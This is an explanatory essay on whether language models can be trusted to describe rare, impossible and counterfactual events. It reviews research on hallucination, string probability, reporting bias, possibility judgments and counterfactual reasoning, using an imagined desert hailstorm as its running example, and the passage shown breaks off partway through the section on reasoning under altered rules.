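# Hallucination or Useful Imagination: How Far to Trust Language Models on Rare and Counterfactual Events

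## Rare, imagined and invented events in a model's text

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask them about ordinary matters and also about events that are rare or never happened, such as a drug reaction that affects one patient in a million, a war that ended the other way, or a treaty nobody signed. The models answer all these questions in the same fluent, detailed prose. Some of what they write reflects knowledge from the training text, and some is made up, which researchers call hallucination. Readers can rarely tell the two apart from the wording alone. To judge how far to rely on a description of an unlikely event, they need some idea of how the model produced it, and they need to decide what they want to establish with it.

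### How a model writes

The program first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. After "The coin landed on", the token "heads" might get 0.7 and "tails" 0.2, with thousands of others sharing the remainder. The program draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers.

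Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This product is the string probability. It describes a sequence of words.

The numbers result from several stages of training, which Wagner and Abend (2025) describe in *Express Your Doubts*. In pretraining, developers adjust the model until it gives high probability to the words that came next in its training text. This produces a base model, which continues text and may not answer a question. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with helpful responses. In the reward-based training that follows, a second model fitted to human preferences typically scores the outputs, and developers adjust the first model towards outputs that score well. These later stages change the goal from reproducing the full range of what people write to producing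 the single best reply.

Pretraining compares a sentence only with other text, not with the world. Later training can reward true answers, and many assistants now look things up, but models still generate sentences token by token, whether they describe the boiling point of water or a storm that never happened.

### A likely sentence and a likely event

Wagner and Abend discuss a coin that favours heads, landing heads, say, 60% of the time. When a base model continues "The coin landed on", the probability it gives "heads" depends on what people write about coins, and models lean towards "heads" even when the prompt describes the coin as fair. An assistant told to predict the next toss has a different task. Guessing heads every time is right most often, so a good predictor puts nearly all its probability on heads. Neither probability need be close to 0.6. To get the model's estimate of the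 coin's bias, a user has to ask for the chance of heads and read the figure in the answer. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction and recommend it over reading token probabilities. They concede that these stated figures are often poorly calibrated, meaning that events a model puts at 70% do not happen 70% of the time. They argue that better training can fix this, whereas token probabilities measure the wrong thing.

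Wording and length make a string's probability even harder to interpret. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) attributes this probability both to the messages the string might express and to whether it expresses them grammatically. The same event can be described as "Sam gave presents to the children" or "Sam gave the children presents", and a model gives each sentence its own probability. Length lowers the probability too. Fifty tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 each have a joint probability of about 10⁻²⁶, whether they state an ordinary fact or a wild invention.

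Even without the effects of wording and length, a gap would remain, because people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, called this reporting bias and looked for it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" outnumbered "was on time" by fifteen to one. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. Writers leave out what readers already know and choose what will interest them.

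People don't write about an event just because it is rare, though. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a scratch on the left bicep, which is unusual but which nobody reports. Text therefore overrepresents rare events that make news and contains almost nothing about those that don't. Someone asking about hail in a desert would find vivid accounts of storms but hardly any of the thousands of dry afternoons, which they would need to know about to judge how often it hails.

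Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three early models with statistics on how often Americans do various things, and found that the models exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than text does. One continuation, for a man who turns on a tap, had his blood sprayed everywhere. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked much larger models for the typical colours of objects and concluded that they could overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. For pictures, however, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, found that more data and bigger models did not make up for what captions omit. For example, people caption a photograph "at the game today!" without counting the 37 people in it. Asking caption writers for the missing information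 did help.

### Rare, counterfactual, impossible, non-existent

A rare event can happen but seldom does. A counterfactual event did not happen, though it may be ordinary, such as rain on a day that stayed dry. An impossible event, such as hailstones falling upwards, would break a law of nature. An inconceivable event, such as hail made of Tuesdays, is one that nobody can even picture.

*Shades of Zero* (2025) found that people can easily tell probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events apart, but rate impossible and inconceivable events about equally likely, at near zero. Likelihood scores therefore don't separate impossible events from inconceivable ones. String probability can miss even the cruder distinction between impossible and unlikely events, as *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that under some conditions models assign higher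 probability to sentences describing the impossible ones.

Errors about things that do not exist start with a false assumption in the question. Asking for the capital of Freedonia, the country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, assumes that the country exists and has a capital. A model that answers with any name has already accepted that assumption. Rare but real things carry a different risk, because the training text may contain so little about them that the model can only guess.

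### What counts as made up

A hallucination is text that presents something as fact when it is false or unsupported by the model's training data, input or sources. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates output that contradicts a source from output that adds to it. If the source names Jane Austen as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, a model that names Charles Dickens contradicts it. If the model names Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, the date may well be correct, but a reader cannot confirm it from that source.

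Grounding an answer means tying each statement in it to a source that supports it, such as a document in the prompt, a page found by search, or a database record. This lets readers check the answer but doesn't guarantee that it is true, since the source may be wrong. Statements without a source may also be true.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to declare which source they have chosen to trust when sources conflict. Suppose the prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher testing summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a researcher testing general knowledge would accept it. Under the proposed definition, evaluators specify a reference world that fixes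 what is true, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Every claim is then true, false or unknown. In their version of the Freedonia question, the model can see an encyclopedia entry that describes the country as fictional. If the model names a capital, that claim is false, but a population of two million is unknown and so doesn't count as a hallucination, because they count only false claims. That seems too lenient when a model states the figure as fact without evidence. A short story about Freedonia is different because it presents nothing as fact.

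### One hailstorm, read four ways

Suppose a model writes this about Marrow Wells, an imaginary desert town:

> On 14 August 2019 hail fell on Marrow Wells for eleven minutes. Stones as big as walnuts broke the windows of the bus station and stripped the date palms, and by evening the main street was under a foot of water.

If the passage is read as a factual claim that this storm happened, it can be checked against the weather station's log for 14 August, radar images, the local paper and the bus company's repair bills. Each detail needs its own check, since there may have been hail on the 15th with no broken windows. The story fits what meteorologists know about storms, but that is no evidence that it took place. If no record of the storm turns up, the conclusion depends on how good the records are. A dry reading from a working automatic gauge is much stronger evidence against the storm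 than a gap in one volunteer's notebook.

A novelist, or an engineer listing hazards, may only want to know whether a storm like this could hit such a town. The log for one afternoon then hardly matters, and they can check instead whether physics allows such a storm and whether one has happened in comparable places. Hail forms when strong updraughts carry water drops high enough to freeze, and a desert thunderstorm can do that. But a description that is possible overall can still include an impossible detail, and the foot of water is more doubtful. Eleven minutes of hail will not melt into a foot of water unless the street collects runoff from a much larger area, so this detail is plausible only if the town lies in the path of a dry riverbed.

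The town's emergency planner instead asks what would happen if walnut-sized hail fell for eleven minutes. The answer is a conditional claim, so the reasoning may be sound even if the records show that 14 August 2019 was dry and the premise is counterfactual. The planner needs to check whether the consequence follows from the premise, given the thickness of the glass, the slope of the street and the state of the drains. Asking again with a different premise helps. Windows should survive pea-sized hail, so if the model still predicts that they break, it has probably reproduced a stock storm story instead of working out the consequences.

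An insurer needs a likelihood claim, which the passage does not contain. Somebody has to add a number, a place and a period, as in "hail of this size strikes Marrow Wells in about one year in fifty". Long station records and counts from similar towns are evidence about that figure, but a single storm neither confirms nor refutes it. With many such figures, one can check calibration, meaning whether events put at 2% happen about twice in a hundred cases. Liu and colleagues likewise distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true", and would score the first only when it is definite enough to turn out false, as "70% likely" is. The string probability of the passage cannot replace the missing number, and reporting bias pushes any impression gathered from text towards overestimating how often hail occurs.

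Proof that the storm happened would also show that it was possible. The reverse doesn't hold, but a reader who finds the passage plausible can easily come to believe that the storm happened.

### Whether making things up has a value of its own

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, object to always treating hallucination as a defect to reduce, as most research does. They take the term confabulation from psychiatry, where it means producing a false memory without intent to deceive. They argue that healthy people do this too, because stories help them make sense of partial information, and that a model that fills gaps with a coherent story shows a related and useful capacity. Eliminating confabulation might also remove some of this storytelling ability.

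Sui and colleagues measured narrativity, the degree to which a text resembles a story. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had marked as stories or not, then ran it over three collections of dialogue replies labelled for hallucination. In all three, hallucinated replies read a little more like stories. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.620 against 0.518 for truthful replies in FaithDial, 0.658 against 0.561 in BEGIN, and 0.655 against 0.638 in HaluEval. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, and BEGIN mixes human and machine writing. HaluEval's hallucinations come from ChatGPT, and there the gap is only 0.017, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Story-like replies also scored as more coherent, though the link was very weak (a pseudo-R² of 0.004). Sui and colleagues did not ask human readers whether they got anything out of the hallucinated replies, and they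 name this as future work.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* that hallucinations might start something valuable, as apparent errors and accidents have in science. People at first took Copernicus's sun-centred system for a factual error, and penicillin began with an accident in Alexander Fleming's laboratory. The survey describes a process with a divergent phase, which produces many ideas, and a convergent phase, which tests and refines them. In both historical cases, the testing seems to have mattered at least as much as the initial idea or accident. Copernicus had arguments for his system, and Fleming's spoiled experiment became valuable only once somebody examined it.

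The best-known reply, Oliver Bown's *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, predates much of this work. It answers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had defended hallucinations as part of GPT's creative strength. Bown, who teaches art and design at the University of New South Wales, thinks GPT is a powerful source of ideas and doesn't object to using models that way, but he argues that people invent freely without mistaking their inventions for fact. He describes creative work as a search in which one process generates candidates and another evaluates them. As an example of what can happen without evaluation, he cites a supermarket's recipe app that recommended a drink whose ingredients would have produced chlorine gas.

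Researchers have since looked for the link inside models. *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025) reported a trade-off between hallucination and creativity across a model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) identified the ten components that mattered most for creative story writing in two small models, then replaced each one's output with its average value while the model answered trivia questions. For several of the ten, this raised accuracy well beyond what the same treatment of 200 random components produced. Pushing the models' internal state in the "creative" direction made the stories more surprising and the trivia answers worse. These results are causal evidence that creativity and hallucination share mechanisms, though only in two models and for short factual answers.

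Reducing hallucination does not always reduce creativity. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tried three known methods of reducing hallucination and measured how varied and original the output became. A method that contrasts the model's early and late layers lowered the scores slightly. Retrieving documents made little difference. In the third method, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, and then revises it. This raised the scores in most of the models, by up to about 12.5%. This last method looks much like Bown's generator with an evaluator attached.

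The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Neither defends a false answer to a plain factual question, and both want models that can invent. Both could welcome the Marrow Wells storm as a possibility or as the premise of an emergency drill. They disagree about whether a model that never presented such a storm as news would describe it any less well. Sui and colleagues suspect that the tendency to confabulate is tied to the capacity for coherent narrative, so that suppressing one would damage the other. Bown holds that the value lies entirely in the invention, and that mistaking it for fact adds only risk.

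## Telling improbable events from impossible ones

An emergency planner can use an invented hailstorm only if such a storm could happen, so it matters whether the model that wrote it can distinguish unusual events from impossible ones. Researchers usually test this with pairs of short sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an event that is impossible or at least less likely. They count how often the model gives the first sentence the higher string probability. Random guessing would be right half the time.

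### Laptops that buy teachers

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, took sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and swapped the nouns to get "The laptop bought the teacher". Both versions contain the same words, so a model can't succeed just by spotting a rare word, and its score has to reflect who did what to whom. In 128 pairs, the swap usually made the event impossible. In another 129, both nouns were people or animals and the swap only made the event unlikely, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny".

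When one sentence in a pair described a possible event and the other an impossible one, the study's five models, dating from 2018 to 2023, gave the possible event the higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both events were possible but one was likelier, the models favored the likelier event in only 74% to 84% of pairs. Human ratings ranked the two sentences correctly in all of the pairs with an impossible event and in 95% of the others.

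The sentences in the unlikely pairs might have been harder in general, so Kauf and colleagues also tested pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". People ranked 99% of these pairs correctly. The models averaged 89%, still below their 96% on impossible events. Larger models did better on the nanny pairs, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored lower than people.

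The models got most pairs right, even though their scores depended mostly on the choice of words and only slightly on how plausible the event was. Across the whole collection, a sentence and its swapped version tended to score high or low together, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.95. When the researchers replaced the words with near-synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings hardly changed (a correlation of 0.90 between the two wordings), but the models' scores had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.56.

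In all these comparisons, the better sentence describes something ordinary. A model that had learned only what usually happens would therefore pass, even if it couldn't tell what is possible. This is a serious gap for rare events, because the real event and the impossible one are both unusual.

### Four kinds of cake

*Shades of Zero* added events from the middle of the range. It gives each of 70 everyday actions four endings, one probable, one improbable, one impossible and one inconceivable. Researchers call these four kinds modal categories. For example, someone bakes a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh, or chills a drink using ice, snow, fire or yesterday.

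In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the descriptions. They chose the intended category for 96% of the probable events and 83% of the inconceivable ones, but for only 63% of the impossible and 55% of the improbable ones. Most disagreements involved neighbouring categories. People called improbable events probable 36% of the time, and called impossible events nonsense (the label for inconceivable events) 24% of the time. The intended categories, which researchers use to score the models, are therefore partly a matter of opinion.

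Another 50 people rated how likely each event was, on a slider from 0 to 100. The averages were 92.2 for probable events, 45.6 for improbable, 5.0 for impossible and 4.2 for inconceivable. The average for improbable events is surprisingly high. A cake in an airfryer is unconventional, but people do not think of it as rare. "Improbable" in these studies often means slightly odd, so a model that can tell such events from impossible ones may still fail with an event that happens once in a million years.

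The third experiment measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to an ending c after a beginning p:

S(c | p) = −log P(c | p)

With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a hundred gives a surprisal of about 4.6, and one in ten thousand gives 9.2. The researchers averaged surprisal over the tokens in each ending so that length alone would not make an ending look improbable. In all five models they tested, three GPT-2 and two Llama 3 models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. A simpler program that estimated probabilities by counting word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not reliably separate the four categories. The neural models had therefore learned more than which phrases people have already written.

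The models' scores still differ from people's judgments of likelihood. Surprisal was higher for a cake in a sigh than for a cake in a freezer, but people rated the likelihood of both kinds of event at practically zero. The extra surprisal must reflect something other than judged likelihood, perhaps how badly the words fit together.

The researchers also examined one model, OLMo, at ten points in its training. The distinction between improbable and impossible events was the last to emerge among the four categories. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in young children, who tend to say that improbable events cannot happen.

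### The explorer and the brake

Michaelov and colleagues examined individual pairs in which the possible event is itself unusual. They varied three properties that normally go together: whether an event is possible, whether it is typical, and whether the word that determines both is related to the rest of the sentence. In "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…", "doctor" is a related word that makes the event possible and typical. "Patient" and "guest" keep the event possible but make it atypical, and only "patient" is related. "Medication", which is related, and "stamp", which is not, both make the event impossible.

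Each English comparison used 154 pairs, and the Mandarin comparisons used 57. In one example, only the verb changes: a student solves, hangs, baffles or restrains a maths problem. The researchers report testing 35 base models from ten families, and they ran the Mandarin test only on models trained on Mandarin.

The models did well when the possible event was typical. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, gave endings like "doctor" a higher probability than endings like "medication" in 98% of pairs. The models did worse when the possible event was unusual.

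The sentence "The car was given a parking ticket by the…" could end with "delinquent", "explorer", "stamp" or "brake". Only the last word differs, so we can compare the sentences by that word's probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that each word starts at one in a million, that being related to cars and tickets multiplies this by 40, and that being unable to hand out a ticket divides it by 10. "Explorer" then stays at 1 in a million, "delinquent" rises to 40, "stamp" falls to 0.1, and "brake" ends up at 4. "Brake" is therefore four times as likely as "explorer", even after a 90% reduction for being impossible.

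| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Odds for the possible ending (invented) | Llama 3.1 8B, correct pairs of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| delinquent (related) | stamp (unrelated) | 400 to 1 | 97.4% |
| delinquent (related) | brake (related) | 10 to 1 | 79.4% |
| explorer (unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 10 to 1 | 79.4% |
| explorer (unrelated) | brake (related) | 1 to 4 | 31.0% |

The last column gives real scores from Michaelov and colleagues, which follow the same order as the invented odds. The first three rows show that the model responds to impossibility, but word association can have a larger effect.

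No model scored above chance, about 50%, on the hardest comparison. Scores ranged from 17% (Gemma 2 9B) to 43% (a small BLOOM model) in English, and from 22% to exactly 50% in Mandarin. A score as low as 17% means that something regularly pushes the model towards the wrong sentence. A statistical analysis of the English pairs pointed to relatedness and typicality, each of which had an effect even after the researchers controlled for the other and for word frequency. Common words also had an advantage, whether or not they made sense.

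To test whether larger models avoid this problem, Michaelov and colleagues used Pythia, a family of ten models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. Among the fully trained models, scores on pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 61% at 14 million parameters to 92% at 12 billion. On pairs like "guest" and "medication", the smallest scored 30%, the largest scored 29%, and none scored above 38%. The largest had scored 46% on these pairs before training, and it got worse because training taught it which words go together.

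The test covers only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does what only a living thing can do. It leaves out events that break the laws of physics, such as hail falling upwards. A reader might also take "by the brake" as the start of "by the brake inspector", though a full stop after the last word should discourage that reading. People had also rated the impossible English sentences as clearly less plausible. The models are all base models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they differ greatly from the assistants people use in late 2026. The test also didn't ask the models any questions, so a model that scores the brake above the explorer might still answer correctly if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

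### Looking past the output

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, suspected that models hold better information about possibility than their string probabilities show. Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers for every token in a sentence. The researchers ran paired sentences from *Shades of Zero* through the model, such as one about a cake in an airfryer and another about a cake in a freezer. They copied the list at the closing full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence.

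They then subtracted one list from the other. For a single pair, the result mixes the difference between improbable and impossible with irrelevant differences between airfryers and freezers. Averaging over N pairs cancels much of the irrelevant part:

v = (1/N) × Σ (rᵢ⁺ − rᵢ⁻)

Here rᵢ⁺ is the list for the improbable sentence in pair i, and rᵢ⁻ is the list for the impossible one. The average, v, is a modal difference vector. Each of the six pairings of the four categories has its own vector.

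To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each sentence's list by v, entry by entry, and added up the products. They labeled the sentence with the larger total improbable. For example, if v were (2, −1), a sentence with the list (3, 1) would total 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and one with the list (1, 2) would total 2×1 − 1×2 = 0, so the first would be the improbable event. Real lists have thousands of entries. The researchers used the original sentences to choose the best layer for each vector, then tested the vectors on three other collections.

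In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or outperformed string probability on every distinction tested. In smaller models the results were mixed, and string probability was better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

The hardest tests used two sets of adversarial pairs, designed to mislead. One was the set of swapped nouns from Kauf and colleagues. The other compared an unrelated but possible word with a related but impossible one, as in "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence with "microscope". String probability handled the first set well but was systematically wrong on the second, while the vectors handled both.

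The second set comes from the same psychology experiment as the parking-ticket sentences, and Michaelov and colleagues also tested all five of the larger models. One of the five, Gemma 2 9B, scored 17% in their tests. That low score therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the information.

The two papers use different words for the same sentences. Michaelov and colleagues describe a microscope funding research as impossible. Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable, because the verb requires a living subject. In their main text, they use "impossible" for events that break a law of nature, such as someone being born with two wings, but in their appendix they also use it for sentence pairs like the microscope example.

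The difference in labels affects how much the reply proves. Lepori and colleagues tracked these distinctions across models of increasing size, across successive layers, and over OLMo's training. In each case the models first separated inconceivable events from all others, then probable from impossible, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The microscope pairs test the first of these distinctions, but a planner who wants to know whether a strange storm is physically possible depends on the last.

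The vectors also show some promise in separating improbable events from impossible ones. Lepori and colleagues used them to predict what share of people would call an event possible. All the participants thought someone could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought so for five days, and 5% for five years. Predictions from Gemma 2 9B's vectors were 94%, 67% and 25%. Predictions from its string probabilities were 59%, 63% and 60%, which barely distinguish the ordinary case from the impossible one.

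Information inside a model may be useful even if the model's output does not show it. A developer could use it to flag impossible details in a draft, for example. Someone who sees only the finished text benefits only if the information also affects what the model writes. Researchers can extract information that a model never uses, and in this case they supplied the labelled examples and chose the layer. Classification also relied on having two nearly identical sentences, whereas a real description of a rare event usually appears without a second version to compare. The predictions about staying awake worked on single sentences, but only after the researchers had fitted them to human answers.

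Lepori and colleagues did a preliminary test of whether the vectors affect a model's writing by adding them to its internal state as it wrote. To complete "Someone fixed the car with a", the unaltered Gemma 2 2B suggested a hammer and a screwdriver. When steered towards the impossible, it suggested "new car" and "broken mirror", and when steered towards the inconceivable, "smile". The method was unreliable. Llama 3.2 3B still suggested a bat for hitting a ball when steered towards the inconceivable. The test shows that the vectors can change what a model writes, but not that the model relies on them when nobody interferes.

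### Asking the model directly

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, asked an assistant, Gemma 3 4B, to classify 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (leaving a real question open), and recorded the model's internal state just before it answered. The statements came from 17 philosophical cases, each with an original version, three rewordings and a similar statement that made sense. For example, one original describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and its sensible counterpart describes a square drawn inside a circle.

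The model chose the expected label 55.3% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes. If the three labels other than "coherent" count as one, its accuracy rises to 82.4%, but calling every statement incoherent would have scored 80%, because 68 of them belonged to that group. The model accepted only 7 of the 17 sensible statements. This error is serious for someone asking about rare events, because a model that treats anything strange as impossible will also reject strange things that are true.

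The model's internal state again contained better information than its answers. Lee trained a simple classifier on the internal state and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on coherent and incoherent statements, so calling everything incoherent would score 0.5. The classifier reached 0.79 at its best layer, compared with 0.67 for the model's own answers. Classifiers that used only the words of the statements scored at most 0.52. But every coherent statement was a control that Lee wrote for the study, so the classifier may have detected something else the controls have in common. These results come from one small model, and the puzzles concern logic and definitions more than the physical world.

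### How improbable?

An insurer also needs to know how improbable a storm is, since one that comes every ten years and one that comes every ten thousand are both possible.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested whether models get the probabilities of rare sentences right. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so the researchers made a language for which they did. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as the whole language. Because they could compute the exact probability of anything that model might write, they could train new models on its sentences and compare the new models' estimates with the truth:

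error(x) = log P_model(x) − log P_true(x)

An error of zero means the new model's probability is correct. With natural logarithms, an error of −2.3 means the probability is a tenth of what it should be.

The new models underestimated the probability of sentences they hadn't seen, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. After several passes through the data, one model estimated the probabilities of its training sentences almost exactly but still underestimated those of new sentences. Training on 30 million sentences instead of one million reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off.

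The model gave too little probability to rare but proper sentences, so it had to give too much to other sequences. The researchers damaged good sentences by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens, and found that the model gave the garbled results too much probability.

Those were small models, and the result concerns sentences, not events. One sentence in the artificial language, "so what's going to happen?", had a probability of about one in 36 million, though it is an ordinary question. The finding is also compatible with reporting bias, since newspapers can make plane crashes seem too common while a model gives too little probability to any particular new sentence about one. If anything, the study is another reason not to infer the chance of an event from the probability of a sentence.

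The alternative is to read the estimate of the chances in the model's output, which is often given in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) had 19 models assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do, and they largely agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, as some take it to mean close to zero and others close to fifty. The upward shift was about two points larger for negative expressions such as "unlikely" than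 for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat that difference as only suggestive.

If a model uses these words the same way in its own writing, a reader will take "side effects are unlikely" to mean a smaller risk than the model assigns to the phrase. Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers steadier but didn't remove the upward shift. It also led to some strange answers, such as GPT-5.4 nano once giving "impossible" a 90% chance.

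Petridis and colleagues then checked whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a word to match, and later asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the starting number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Always answering 50 would have produced an average error of 25, and four of the smaller models did worse.

An error of four or five points hardly matters when the chance is around 60%, but for rare events it can be larger than the probability itself. If hail hits Marrow Wells in one year out of fifty, the chance is 2% a year. If a model described this as "very unlikely" and then converted the phrase to 5%, the error would be only three points, but the estimate would be two and a half times the actual chance. The models also had to answer in whole percentages, so they couldn't express a chance between 0%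 and 1%. A risk of one in a thousand and a risk of one in a million would both have to be rounded to 0% or 1%. For rare events it is better to ask for odds, or for the expected number of cases in a million.

A tester then has to check the model's number against what happens, which is slow for rare events. Suppose a model gives a thousand separate events a chance of one in a thousand each. If it is right, about one should occur, but there is a 37% chance that none will. If the true risk is three times as high, there is still a 20% chance that no more than one will occur, so the tester could easily miss the error. With one forecast a year for Marrow Wells, a thousand forecasts would take a thousand years. The tester would have to pool forecasts for many towns, and a good average across them could still hide a bad figure for Marrow Wells.

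## Reasoning under altered rules and absurd evidence

A planner who asks what walnut-sized hail would do to Marrow Wells needs the model to reason from a premise that may be false. The model can fail by ignoring the premise and answering from what it has learned, or by accepting a premise that a sensible adviser would reject. Researchers have looked for the first failure mainly in arithmetic and games with changed rules, and for the second in medical trials edited to make no sense.

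### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes counterfactual inference in three steps. Suppose the number of roof tiles a house loses in a storm, y, depends on the width of the hailstones in centimetres, x, and on everything else about the house and the day, u:

y = 2x + u

One afternoon, stones 1 cm wide break 5 tiles. How many would have broken if the stones had been 4 cm wide?

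1. Infer the unseen part from what happened. Since 5 = 2×1 + u, u is 3. Perhaps the roof is old.
2. Set x to 4 and leave everything else alone.
3. Predict the result with the same u: y = 2×4 + 3 = 11.

Someone who skips the first step and assumes an average house, with u at 0, gets 8. That is a fair estimate for houses in general, but it doesn't use the evidence from the storm about this house.

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested whether neural networks can learn these steps. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence held pairs of x and y that followed one rule, y = βx + u, with β changing from sequence to sequence. It ended with a pointer to one of the pairs and a new value, x′. The network had to predict what y would have been for that pair, without being told β or u. Combining Pearl's steps gives a shortcut:

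y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

For the roof, this is 5 + 2×(4 − 1) = 11. The network therefore has to estimate β from the examples, find the right pair and adjust that pair's y.

The networks learned to do this, and their errors shrank as they saw more examples in a sequence. A small version of GPT-2, which has the same basic design as today's chatbots, did best. It depended on attention, the component that lets a network copy information from earlier in a sequence, and a version without attention did no better than always guessing the average. Deeper networks and more varied training data also reduced the error.

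These networks were trained only on this task, and in their equations a single observation determines u exactly. An observation of a real event usually fits more than one explanation. Five broken tiles might mean an old roof or a strong gust, and larger stones could cause different losses in each case. The study shows that this kind of network can carry out the three steps, but not that a chatbot does so when it answers in prose.

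In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023) tested whether five early language models would follow a false premise. For example, after "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", the right continuation has families feeding cats cabbages rather than fish. In the larger of two test sets, GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the answer that fitted the false premise in 71% of items. When the text instead stated the true fact, such as that cats are carnivores, GPT-3 favoured that same answer in only 2.5% of items.

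But the word "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely even if the model ignores the "if". To check for this, Li and colleagues began the next sentence with "In reality", which should make "fish" more likely again. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell to 28%, while the other four models' preferences moved by less than nine points. On a smaller set taken from psychology experiments, even GPT-3 fell only from 69% to 56%. Much of the apparent reasoning was word association, which also made "brake" more likely than "explorer" as the giver of a parking ticket.

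### Addition in base nine

Arithmetic leaves less room for word association. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed one condition in each of 11 tasks that models performed fairly well, keeping the general method the same. They reasoned that a model that had learned the method should do about as well under the new condition.

One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, we start with the right-hand column, where 7 + 2 makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so we write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. Converted to base 10, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81. A model that treats 27 and 62 as base-10 numbers answers 89, which can't be a base-9 number because it contains a 9.

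A wrong answer might only mean that the model had misunderstood the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler comprehension check for each task. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. For example, 30 comes after 28. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when it was asked to think step by step.

| Task | Altered condition | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
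|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | Directions rotated by 180° | 98% | 9% | 100% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |

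GPT-4 usually passed the check but still failed the task. The chess score was close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity with a base therefore seems to have mattered more than its closeness to base 10.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum. A model that only recited should fail almost completely under a new rule, while one with a fully general method should score about the same as under the usual rule. GPT-4 usually fell in between. Scores on the usual and altered versions also tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that some skill carried over.

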